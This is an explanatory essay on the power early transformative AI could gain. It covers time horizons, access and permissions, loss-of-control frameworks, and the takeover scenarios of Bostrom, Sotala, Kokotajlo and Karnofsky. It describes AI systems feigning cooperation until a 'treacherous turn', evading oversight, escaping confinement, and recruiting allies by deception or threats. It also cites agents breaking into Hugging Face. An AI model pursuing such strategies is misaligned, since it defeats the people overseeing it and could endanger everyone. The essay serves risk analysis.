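# What early transformative AI systems could do, and what power it would give them

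## How ability and access combine into power

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The first such systems, called early transformative AI, may still be weak at many things people find easy. How much such a system could do depends partly on how good it is at each kind of task and partly on what it can reach, including computers, data, money, institutions and people. For example, a mediocre system that runs a power grid can do far more damage than a brilliant one confined to an isolated computer.

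### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk one of its priorities. He gave two definitions. The short one is the comparison with the two revolutions. Under the longer one, an AI system is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

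- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. One reason is that the short definition is about what actually happens, while much of the long one is about what a system could do if somebody let it.

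Under either definition, a system could be transformative because of what it can do in a few domains, even if it fell well short of both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, in the usage Karnofsky cited, means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain of interest. His main illustration was a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such a system might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, even if it could do little else.

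Narrow technologies have had enormous effects before. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point to nuclear weapons, which changed warfare and international relations without becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity. They argue that transformative changes of every size share practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced it was. They also rightly complain that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, from a lasting effect on one important domain, to a technology that spreads through every sector, to a break on the scale of the industrial revolution. They judge that electricity did not reach that last level on its own.

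Other definitions of transformative AI set different thresholds. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked about AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems could meet that definition, but a major advance in surveillance would not, however much it changed politics. Karnofsky's definition covers both cases, so it is better suited to questions about power. It is also very demanding. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote, later published a note solely to stress that it meant a much larger change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

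### Capability profiles

A capability profile lists a system's level of ability in each domain, without averaging them into one score. An expert-level system is about as good at a task as a skilled human professional, and a superhuman system is clearly better at it than the best humans. The difference matters for power because a firm can already hire human experts. An expert-level bookkeeping system would let it get more bookkeeping done for less money, but a system with superhuman skill at finding flaws in software would give it an ability it couldn't hire at any price.

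Real profiles are uneven, or "jagged" in the word researchers use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, give a good example. In July 2025 leading models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. Yet in February 2026, when the assessment came out, models still did badly at counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advert on a website could derail an agent's whole task. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages.)

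One skill is decent evidence of another in people, but not in AI systems. Anyone who wins medals in mathematics can count the chairs in a photograph, but an AI system that is equally good at mathematics may not be able to. A silly mistake in one domain is also poor evidence that the system is weak in another.

A weakness limits an AI system most when each step of a task depends on the one before, because a step the system can't do blocks all the later ones. The weakness matters least when someone else can do that step. Karnofsky gave a benign example from research, where human scientists working alongside AI systems might make faster progress than the systems would alone. A hired worker or an accomplice could fill a gap in the same way.

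AI systems also develop some abilities sooner than others. Karnofsky expected that a system able to do most jobs would far surpass people in some domains. If people wait until AI matches humans at everything before thinking about its power, it will probably already be superhuman at several things.

### Time horizon, and why the success rate matters

The usual measure of a model's ability to do long tasks is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Length means the working time a skilled human would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself take ten minutes or a day to do a two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, tracks this measure for leading models.

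The method is simple enough. METR's researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

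Bengio and colleagues report that the best software agents when they wrote had a horizon of just over two hours at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, the two success rates commonly used. The horizons differ by a factor of about five because success falls slowly as tasks lengthen, so tasks must be much shorter to raise the success rate. That factor puts k at roughly 0.86. If the same curve held outside this range, a 95% success rate would require tasks of about four minutes, and a 20% success rate would correspond to tasks of about ten hours.

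The relevant figure depends on the consequences of failure. A hospital cannot use an agent that gets half its cases wrong, and even the 80% figure overstates how useful the system would be there. Someone who can retry freely can use a less reliable agent, if they can recognise a success. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each produce at least one success about 89% of the time. The real figure would often be lower, because a model tends to get stuck in the same place. Still, a low success rate on long tasks is less reassuring than it looks where retrying is easy and nobody notices the failures.

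Time horizons have since grown well past two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives METR's figure for the model Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, corrected from roughly 14.5, and puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. It also notes that several newer models have no published horizon. When METR moved to a new task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

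The measure covers well-specified software tasks and leaves out most of the profile. A model with a 12-hour horizon on those tasks may have a far shorter one at negotiating a contract or running a warehouse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the metric, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Those improvements would help in many domains, but only tests in each domain can show how much.

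### Access

Access means the accounts, tools, data, money, computers and people that a system can reach or may use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, offer a more exact vocabulary for it. Writing for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, they set a system's abilities and inclinations aside, on the ground that researchers do not yet understand well enough how those lead to a loss of control. They look at the surroundings instead, and separate three parts:

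- The deployment context is the intended use together with the specific environment in which the system works.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers the system.
- Permissions are the authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances.

An AI agent in a company's accounts department might have the job of paying suppliers. That job is its deployment context, its link to the company's bank is an affordance, and a rule that it may pay bills under $500 without a signature is a permission. A manager who worries about the agent can move it to a less sensitive job, cut the link or lower the limit. Stix and colleagues recommend the old security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires.

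An agent can have an affordance without having permission to use it. If the bank's software fails to enforce the $500 limit, the agent can move any sum, whatever the rule says. The agents from OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models, in July 2026 had no permission to be there.

Bengio and colleagues also divide the environment into access and permissions, but they add criticality, the importance of the systems that the AI touches. For example, an agent with broad permissions over a company's holiday calendar could cause little more than inconvenience, because the calendar is not a critical system.

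Ability and access can also increase each other, so multiplying them as if they were fixed gives the wrong picture. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions, which would turn skill at persuasion into access. Bengio and colleagues report that many current models do better at mathematics and science when they have more computing power to work through a problem, so gaining access to more computers would make such a system more able. Tests of a model's abilities with modest computing power may therefore understate what it could do with much more.

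### Six forms of power

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including ones that others would try to prevent. The word is too broad to use for every case, because an AI system that can empty a bank account has little in common with one that can persuade a minister to adopt a policy. Six forms of power cover most of what matters for early transformative AI.

| Form of power | What it consists of | Access it mainly needs |
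|---|---|---|
| Control of computers | Running, copying, changing or stopping software, including on other people's machines | Networks, credentials, cloud accounts |
| Influence over people | Changing what people believe or do | Conversations, an audience, personal data |
| Money and labour | Paying for things and getting work done, by people or by other AI systems | Bank accounts, customers, staff |
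| Technical invention | Producing new science, designs, software or weapons | Data, computing power, laboratories, people who build |
| Delegated authority | Making decisions that others carry out because an institution has handed them over | A mandate, the right to sign off |
| Influence over later AI systems | Shaping how developers train, test and deploy the next models | A developer's code, training data and test results |

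These forms of power can be converted into one another, some more easily than others. An AI system with money can rent computers. One with influence over people can use it to gain authority, and with that authority, control of budgets. Technical invention is hard to convert without help, because somebody has to build the machines the system designs.

Delegated authority differs from the other sources of power because a system needs no particular skill to hold it. A mediocre program has power over loan applicants if a bank follows its scores. Influence over later AI systems is also unusual, because it can outlast the system that exercised it. If a flawed model helps write the tests for its successor, any flaws it introduces into the tests remain after it is switched off.

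Access alone can greatly change how much power an AI system has. Bengio and colleagues compare a system that has access to cloud computing with a customer-service chatbot. Suppose the same model does both jobs, so its ability is identical. If we measure power by control of computers, the model has a lot of power when it has cloud access, because it can start new machines and may be able to copy out its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. It has almost none as a chatbot, because it can only write messages to customers.

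But the chatbot talks to thousands of people a day, while the cloud agent may talk only to a few engineers, so the ranking reverses for influence over people. The chatbot deployment has a different form of power and isn't simply safer. How much each form of power matters depends on the model's abilities. A model that is superhuman at persuasion but poor at system administration might be more dangerous answering complaints than running servers.

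### Loss of control

People could lose control of a powerful AI system if there is "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it", according to Yoshua Bengio in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel, whose 40 experts the UN General Assembly appointed, and chairs the separate *International AI Safety Report*. A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what the developers, the users or society intend. Bengio says all three conditions were present in the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's brief behind his statement, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

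The second and third conditions are the same as ability and access, but the first is open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it. Stix and colleagues go further and argue that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even if no system had a misaligned goal. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get for themselves, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. If they are right, solving alignment would remove one trigger but not the vulnerability, so capability and access are worth studying even for systems whose goals look fine.

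How bad would it be? Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They found three broad degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
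- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The boundaries between these categories are inexact, but the categories are still useful because people use "loss of control" for all of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The two usages are compatible as long as writers state how severe the loss is.

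For active loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human oversight and people cannot reliably direct or stop it, Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities:

- agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating and using tools in spite of obstacles
- deception: behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others
- theory of mind: inferring what people believe, want and will do
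- situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test
- oversight evasion: getting round monitoring, or disabling it
- persuasion: convincing people to act or to believe something
- autonomous replication and adaptation: creating and maintaining copies or variants of itself

They call the list non-exhaustive and say that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be required, and at what level. Some of the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected require superintelligence, while Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The question is hard partly because the answer depends on the system's access. A system that already runs on poorly monitored computers has less need to evade oversight, and one that can pay people may need less skill at persuasion.

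Most of the seven items are about dealing with people and their monitoring. None covers technical invention or earning money. That makes sense for a list of ways to escape control, but it makes the list a poor guide to how much power a system would have. For example, a system could score low on nearly every item and still design a weapon for somebody who asked.

Passive loss of control requires even less of an AI system. People hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee or reverse them, and no system has to resist anybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. Control also comes in degrees and can differ from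 person to person. A ministry that lets an AI system decide benefit claims, and then loses the staff who could check the decisions, has given up some control even if the system does exactly what its makers intended. The minister may feel more in control than before, while a claimant who wants to appeal has less control because nobody can explain the decision.

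## Bostrom's AI with one superhuman skill

An AI system with one outstanding ability might use it to gain the others it needs to take over the world. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made this argument in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected AI systems to have very uneven skills. A system might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that can answer intelligence-test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". So he asked which abilities would matter most to a system trying to gain control.

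### The six superpowers

His answer was a list of six "cognitive superpowers". Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, summarised them in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), along with their uses in a takeover:

| Superpower | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome opposition |
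| Social manipulation | Win support, get free of human control, steer what people do |
| Hacking | Steal computers, money and infrastructure, or break out of confinement |
| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to spend on the takeover |

A system has the hacking superpower only if its hacking ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, including every security team, intelligence agency and other AI system. A system can therefore be superhuman at hacking without having the superpower, and a test against individual experts can't show that it has one. A system could also lose a superpower without getting worse, because everyone else improved.

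It makes sense to measure an AI's abilities against those of the rest of civilisation because opposition is the main obstacle to a takeover. Bostrom argued that a society no more intelligent than present humans could eventually spread through much of the accessible universe if it was patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and unopposed. Some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas would also be enough. If he is right, taking over the world requires surprisingly little ability in absolute terms, but a large lead over whoever might resist.

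All six items are skills, so delegated authority has no place on the list.

### The four phases of a takeover

Bostrom's scenario has a single AI system and runs through four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself. At first it depends on its programmers for nearly everything. As it becomes more capable, it does a growing part of the work on its own improvement.
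2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The system becomes the main source of its own progress. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, which produces an intelligence explosion. Along the way it may develop whatever superpowers it lacked.
3. **Covert preparation.** The system uses its strategizing ability to make a robust long-term plan. It behaves cooperatively so that nobody shuts it down, and it escapes from human control if the plan requires that.
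4. **Overt implementation.** The system has become so strong that it no longer needs to hide anything. It pursues its goals openly, and it might begin by killing the humans who could oppose it.

By the start of the last phase the system has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. Bostrom called the switch from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". It makes AI systems hard to test, because a system in the covert phase would behave as well as a safe one, or better. People would have their best chance to intervene before the covert phase, when the system is still too weak to plan around them.

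### From one superpower to the rest

The argument depends mostly on the second phase. Bostrom wrote that, for a system able to raise its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". A system without empathy or political acumen could write new modules to supply them. The only superpower it would need at the start is therefore intelligence amplification.

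How quickly this happens depends on a simple relation that Miles Brundage describes in his review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

dI/dt = E / R

After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system replaces people as the source of most of the effort E, so E rises with the system's intelligence I. Suppose E is proportional to I and difficulty R is proportional to I^a, where a measures how fast the problems get harder. I then grows at a rate proportional to I^(1−a). If difficulty stays constant (a = 0), growth is exponential. If difficulty rises in step with intelligence (a = 1), the system improves at a steady pace and there is no explosion. If difficulty rises faster than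 that, progress slows even as the system gets smarter.

The critics Brundage cites dispute different parts of this relation. Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might run into exponentially growing complexity, which would mean a high value of a. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress much faster, so more effort might not help much. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that intelligence, I, is a single quantity. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, and that "there's no one place to improve it". If so, one project would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else's combined work.

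Hanson's objection is strongest against the claim that an AI with one superpower could acquire the other five. A system could be brilliant at designing learning algorithms and still have no data for learning how to negotiate a ceasefire. One participant in the reading group argued similarly that a system could not learn military and industrial secrets until people trusted it, and that projects involving trial and error in the outside world take time, perhaps long enough for a competitor to catch up.

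An AI might also be able to use other superpowers to gain the ones it lacks. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with a social manipulation superpower could get human researchers to improve it, and that one with enough money could pay them to do so. But when one reader proposed an AI that trades its way to a large share of the world's wealth, another answered that governments would close the stock markets before it got that far. A third pointed out that a trading system might earn billions but would have to buy and run companies to get much further.

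Greater intelligence might also bring less power than Bostrom assumed. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, noted that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without giving any species power comparable to ours. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to humans as a human relates to a mouse. "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Davis asked. One reader replied that some AI systems might be like the elephant and others like the human, and people would still have to worry about the second kind.

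Nobody has measured I^a for a system that improves itself, so calculation can't settle the argument. A system with one superpower could plausibly use it to gain others, but whether it could do so quickly is doubtful. Speed matters because a superpower is a lead over everyone else. A system that needed ten years to turn research skill into political skill would probably face rivals that had both.

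### Catastrophe with less ability

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, argued that Bostrom's standard is higher than a catastrophe requires. He points out that superintelligence interests us mainly because it would include the abilities needed for a takeover, and that a system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on three that can do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

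He also lowers the advantage that a system would need, from a decisive strategic advantage to a major one. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would cause such a catastrophe without ever having a decisive strategic advantage.

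The skill an AI would need to threaten the world depends on everyone else's defences. It would need less skill at biological warfare, for example, where vaccines and disease surveillance are poor. In some circumstances, access matters far more than ability, and no unusual skill is necessary. As Sotala notes, someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal.

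A system might also turn on people much earlier than Bostrom's would. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding if it acts today. Waiting a year would raise that to 50%, but there is an 85% chance that a rival AI would act first and leave it no chance of success. Waiting therefore gives it only a 7.5% chance overall, so a system that cared only about success would act today. The attempt would probably fail, but it might still kill a great many people. Sotala adds that such a system might only be trying to reach a position where stronger AI systems could not dominate it, rather than to rule the world.

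His routes to disaster are combinations of choices from several menus:

| Part of the scenario | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| How AI becomes capable enough | One system surges ahead; a group of systems surges ahead; a system gains a crucial capability; power shifts gradually to AI |
| How it becomes free to act | It escapes by manipulating people or through a technical weakness; people release it; it stays confined but is effectively in control |
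| How much advantage it gains | Major or decisive |
| When it stops cooperating | At a very low to a very high level of capability |
| How many systems are involved | One or several |

A single system could pull ahead quickly through an intelligence explosion like the one Bostrom describes. This could also happen if plenty of spare computing power already exists when the right software is developed, or if fast AI researchers design faster hardware for themselves. People might release a system for profit, for criminal or terrorist purposes, on ethical grounds, or out of desperation. They might also release it because they trust its values or think it too weak to matter.

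*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) had already listed the gradual route, which requires no attack, as one of four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage. As AI systems make up more of the economy, the incentive grows to build more of them and give them more control. In one of the later examples, a company follows the product and strategy advice of a confined AI adviser. The advice has always been right, so no employee will risk their job by ignoring it. The company grows more powerful, its actions become more questionable, and code written by the adviser secretly sabotages competitors' AI projects.

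"Disjunctive" means that any one of the routes would be enough. If five independent routes each had a 5% probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%. But Sotala's routes are not independent. Most of them require AI systems that are both capable and badly aligned, so solving alignment would block many of them at once. A long list of routes can therefore make disaster look more likely than it is. The list is mainly useful for correcting the opposite error, which is to find a flaw in Bostrom's one detailed scenario and conclude that the danger has gone. It also widens the period of concern, because crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence, according to the publisher's summary of Sotala's chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*.

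### What the conquistadors suggest

Even complete domination may not require a lead over the rest of the world combined. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued this using three early sixteenth-century conquests, which he summarised in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire after landing with about a thousandth as many troops as its capital had. Francisco Pizarro kidnapped the Inca emperor and went on to conquer his empire, which was even larger. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean to give Portugal control of its trade.

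In Kokotajlo's view, none of them had overwhelming technology. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but Spanish soldiers could still be killed, and Afonso's opponents had weapons much like his own. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that they would have lacked experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had practised conquest elsewhere and knew whom to recruit, when to break a promise and which outrages people would tolerate.

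By analogy, an AI system might need only somewhat better software, strategy and diplomacy than its opponents. The conflict might be between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers. If that group won, its advisers could end up as the real rulers.

The obvious objection is that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, played a central part in the conquest of the Americas, as Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* argue. Kokotajlo replies, in part, that if disease removed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size really beat one 1,000 times its size, which is still astonishing. This assumes that power falls in proportion to population. A state that loses nine people in ten may also lose its chain of command, its harvests and its ability to raise an army. If its power fell by 99.9%, the ratio would drop to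 ten to one. However, disease did not help Afonso, so it can't explain all three cases.

By Kokotajlo's own figure, local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, or about 49 for every Spaniard. This makes the conquest of Mexico look less like a tiny force beating an empire and more like a regional war that a small group of newcomers won. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his argument, since the small group succeeded by recruiting allies. But an AI system would then need something similar, such as divided opponents and people willing to fight on its side.

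Another problem is that much of the evidence for Spanish cunning comes from the Spaniards. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how their letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and infantilised the people they conquered. Such accounts would make the invaders look shrewd and their opponents naive.

Kokotajlo read several history books after his first essay and did not change his overall view. His examples refute the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else put together. They are much weaker evidence of how often a small force succeeds, because he chose them for their success. They also come from places where the losers had little warning. Japan faced a wide technological gap in the 1850s, but it had time to see what foreign powers were doing elsewhere, and it modernised without being conquered. People have been discussing AI takeover for decades,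 which ought to help, but only if people act on the warnings.

### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

Bostrom, Sotala and Kokotajlo mostly assume that the ability belongs to an agent with its own goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes that superhuman ability could instead be spread over a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services.

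Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translation service could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its only task would be to turn one text into another. A plan for the future of the world would not help with that task. Drexler would build other abilities the same way, including the ability to create new services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that agents are useful products of such a system but not central to it.

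Recursive improvement still happens in this model, but no individual system improves itself. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those of AI research. Specialised tools could speed up each part of the research while people chose the aims and tested the products. The translation service would not need the ability to redesign itself, because a separate development process would redesign it.

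Drexler accordingly distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A laboratory might have a service that is superhuman at finding software flaws, but the service would not be an actor with a hacking superpower. The people who decide how to use the service would hold the power, which could still be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Drexler lists help for malicious users among the risks of his model. He writes that his work highlights the question of "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities".

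If he is right about the order of events, Bostrom's scenario would also be harder for an AI to carry out. A dangerous agent would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services for security, forecasting and engineering, and people could have used them to prepare defences. Since a superpower is a lead over the rest of civilisation, the same agent would have a weaker superpower in that world than in ours.

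The standard reply is that people will build general agents anyway. Someone who wants money would rather have a system that earns it than a catalogue of services to coordinate. A government or company hoping to dominate its rivals would have a reason to build an agent before anyone finished the defences. A single agent might also work better than many services combined. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler at length, called the ideas important in *Comments on CAIS* but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote that large language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that their development now seemed likely. He still saw no persuasive argument that they were worth more than a well-organised set of services.

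The reply weakens Drexler's forecast more than his advice. Companies do sell general agents, but that doesn't show that they have to give every agent broad access. A hospital can still buy a service that only reads scans.

### The order in which abilities arrived

In Bostrom's scenario, the system first becomes good at improving itself and can later acquire the social skills that people don't expect from computers. Real development has gone in roughly the opposite order. Language models trained on huge amounts of human writing could hold a sympathetic conversation or draft a political speech years before they could do useful AI research.

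No single ability has since advanced far beyond the others. AI agents now do some of the AI research at the companies that build them, the model Claude Mythos Preview has performed well in simulated network attacks, and AI systems have beaten expert human persuaders in experiments. These abilities come from general-purpose models that developers improve at many things at once. Converting one superpower into another therefore matters less than it did in 2014, because a system may not need to build its own social skills if it has already learned them in training. The breadth of these models also counts against Drexler's expectation that specialised systems would provide the specialised services.

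None of these abilities amounts to a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because they are measured against individual people or fixed targets rather than the rest of civilisation. To have one, a system would also have to surpass its developer's rivals, since several companies compete at the frontier.

AI systems have already acted against people's wishes before becoming very powerful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing close to a decisive advantage. This fits Sotala's view that the threshold for non-cooperation varies better than it fits a long period of perfect behaviour, though a break-in is much less serious than an attempted takeover. The incident doesn't rule out that a more capable system would wait longer.

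The first phase is the part of Bostrom's account that best matches what has happened so far. AI systems are contributing more and more to their own improvement while people still direct the work. The second phase depends on AI reaching the crossover, and the share of work that AI does is an unreliable guide to whether it has. A system could write nearly all of a company's code and still do little to speed up progress, if the scarce inputs are computing power and good judgement about what to try.

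## Karnofsky's population of human-level AI workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI systems might be able to overpower humanity without being better than a skilled person at anything. He agreed that a system with Bostrom's superpowers would be dangerous, but he thought that enough AI systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity by outnumbering people, gathering more resources and acting together. He compared them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

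Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to, and assumes that "for some weird reason" developers keep building systems that coordinate against humanity. He then asks what would happen next. His argument concerns the power such systems would have, and he does not estimate how likely an attack is.

### How many copies could run

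Training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a model can therefore use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies. The number it could run for a year is

copies = training computation / (computation per second per copy × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds)

Karnofsky based his inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level system would need. He assumed that a system able to do anything a person can do when working remotely would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations (elementary calculations), and that each copy would use 10^14 operations per second. The formula then gives about 320 million copies, or "several hundred million" in his words. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves,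 and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky chose both inputs for a scenario in which human-level AI arrives early. His figure for the computation needed to run a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of the computation available in 2036. Using her central estimates for both would reduce the result to about 3 million copies, but the smaller amount of training computation would be less likely to produce a human-level system. Karnofsky notes that under all of her central assumptions, the system would arrive later and the population would be larger than his.

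Real training runs have been much smaller. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a model was about 5 × 10^26 operations. With the same running cost, that gives about 160,000 copies, which is roughly the workforce of one very large technology company. The number also depends heavily on the running cost:

| Training computation | 10^13 per second per copy | 10^14 per second per copy | 10^15 per second per copy |
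|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 1.6 million copies | 160,000 copies | 16,000 copies |
| 10^30 operations | 3.2 billion copies | 320 million copies | 32 million copies |

Nobody knows which column is right, because nobody has built such a system. For today's language models, a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second would therefore need about 10^13 operations per second. If it had to try everything ten times to match one human worker, it would need ten times as much computation per worker. Chips also sit idle much of the time while data is moved to them, which reduces the number of copies they can run. On the other hand, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models.

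The two rows differ by a factor of 2,000. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, found that the computation used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. If that continued, training runs would reach 10^30 operations about five years after the 5 × 10^26 estimate, which is earlier than Karnofsky assumed. Growth that fast may not last, since chips, electricity and money are limited.

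If human-level AI arrived early, the starting population would be smaller. If a training run of 5 × 10^27 operations produced the first human-level system, its owner could use the same amount of computation to run about 1.6 million copies for a year. That would be a very large workforce for one company, but far smaller than the human population. Karnofsky's argument would then depend on how fast the AI population grew.

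Companies already run AI agents in large numbers. In August 2026, about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That is about a fifth of 160,000 and a ten-thousandth of 320 million. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human labour.

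Neither figure includes the agents that customers run, so the total is much higher. But these agents are not workers in Karnofsky's sense, because his workers could each do a whole remote job alone. Anthropic reports that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area of the company's AI research that it measured.

### Turning numbers into power

Each AI copy in Karnofsky's scenario might be about as skilled as a scientist, software engineer or financial trader. The population would grow mostly because the copies could earn money and spend it on more computers to run more copies. They could also research how to run more copies on the same computers. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

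They would still depend on computers that people could switch off. Karnofsky's answer is that they would try to get an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without interference. He suggests several ways they might do so:

- They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names.
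- They might take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work.
- If they already operated drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

The copies could use a headquarters to buy more computers, recruit more people, design weapons and build robots. People might hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small but well-armed countries. The copies could also spread across several sites, so that destroying one would not be enough to stop them.

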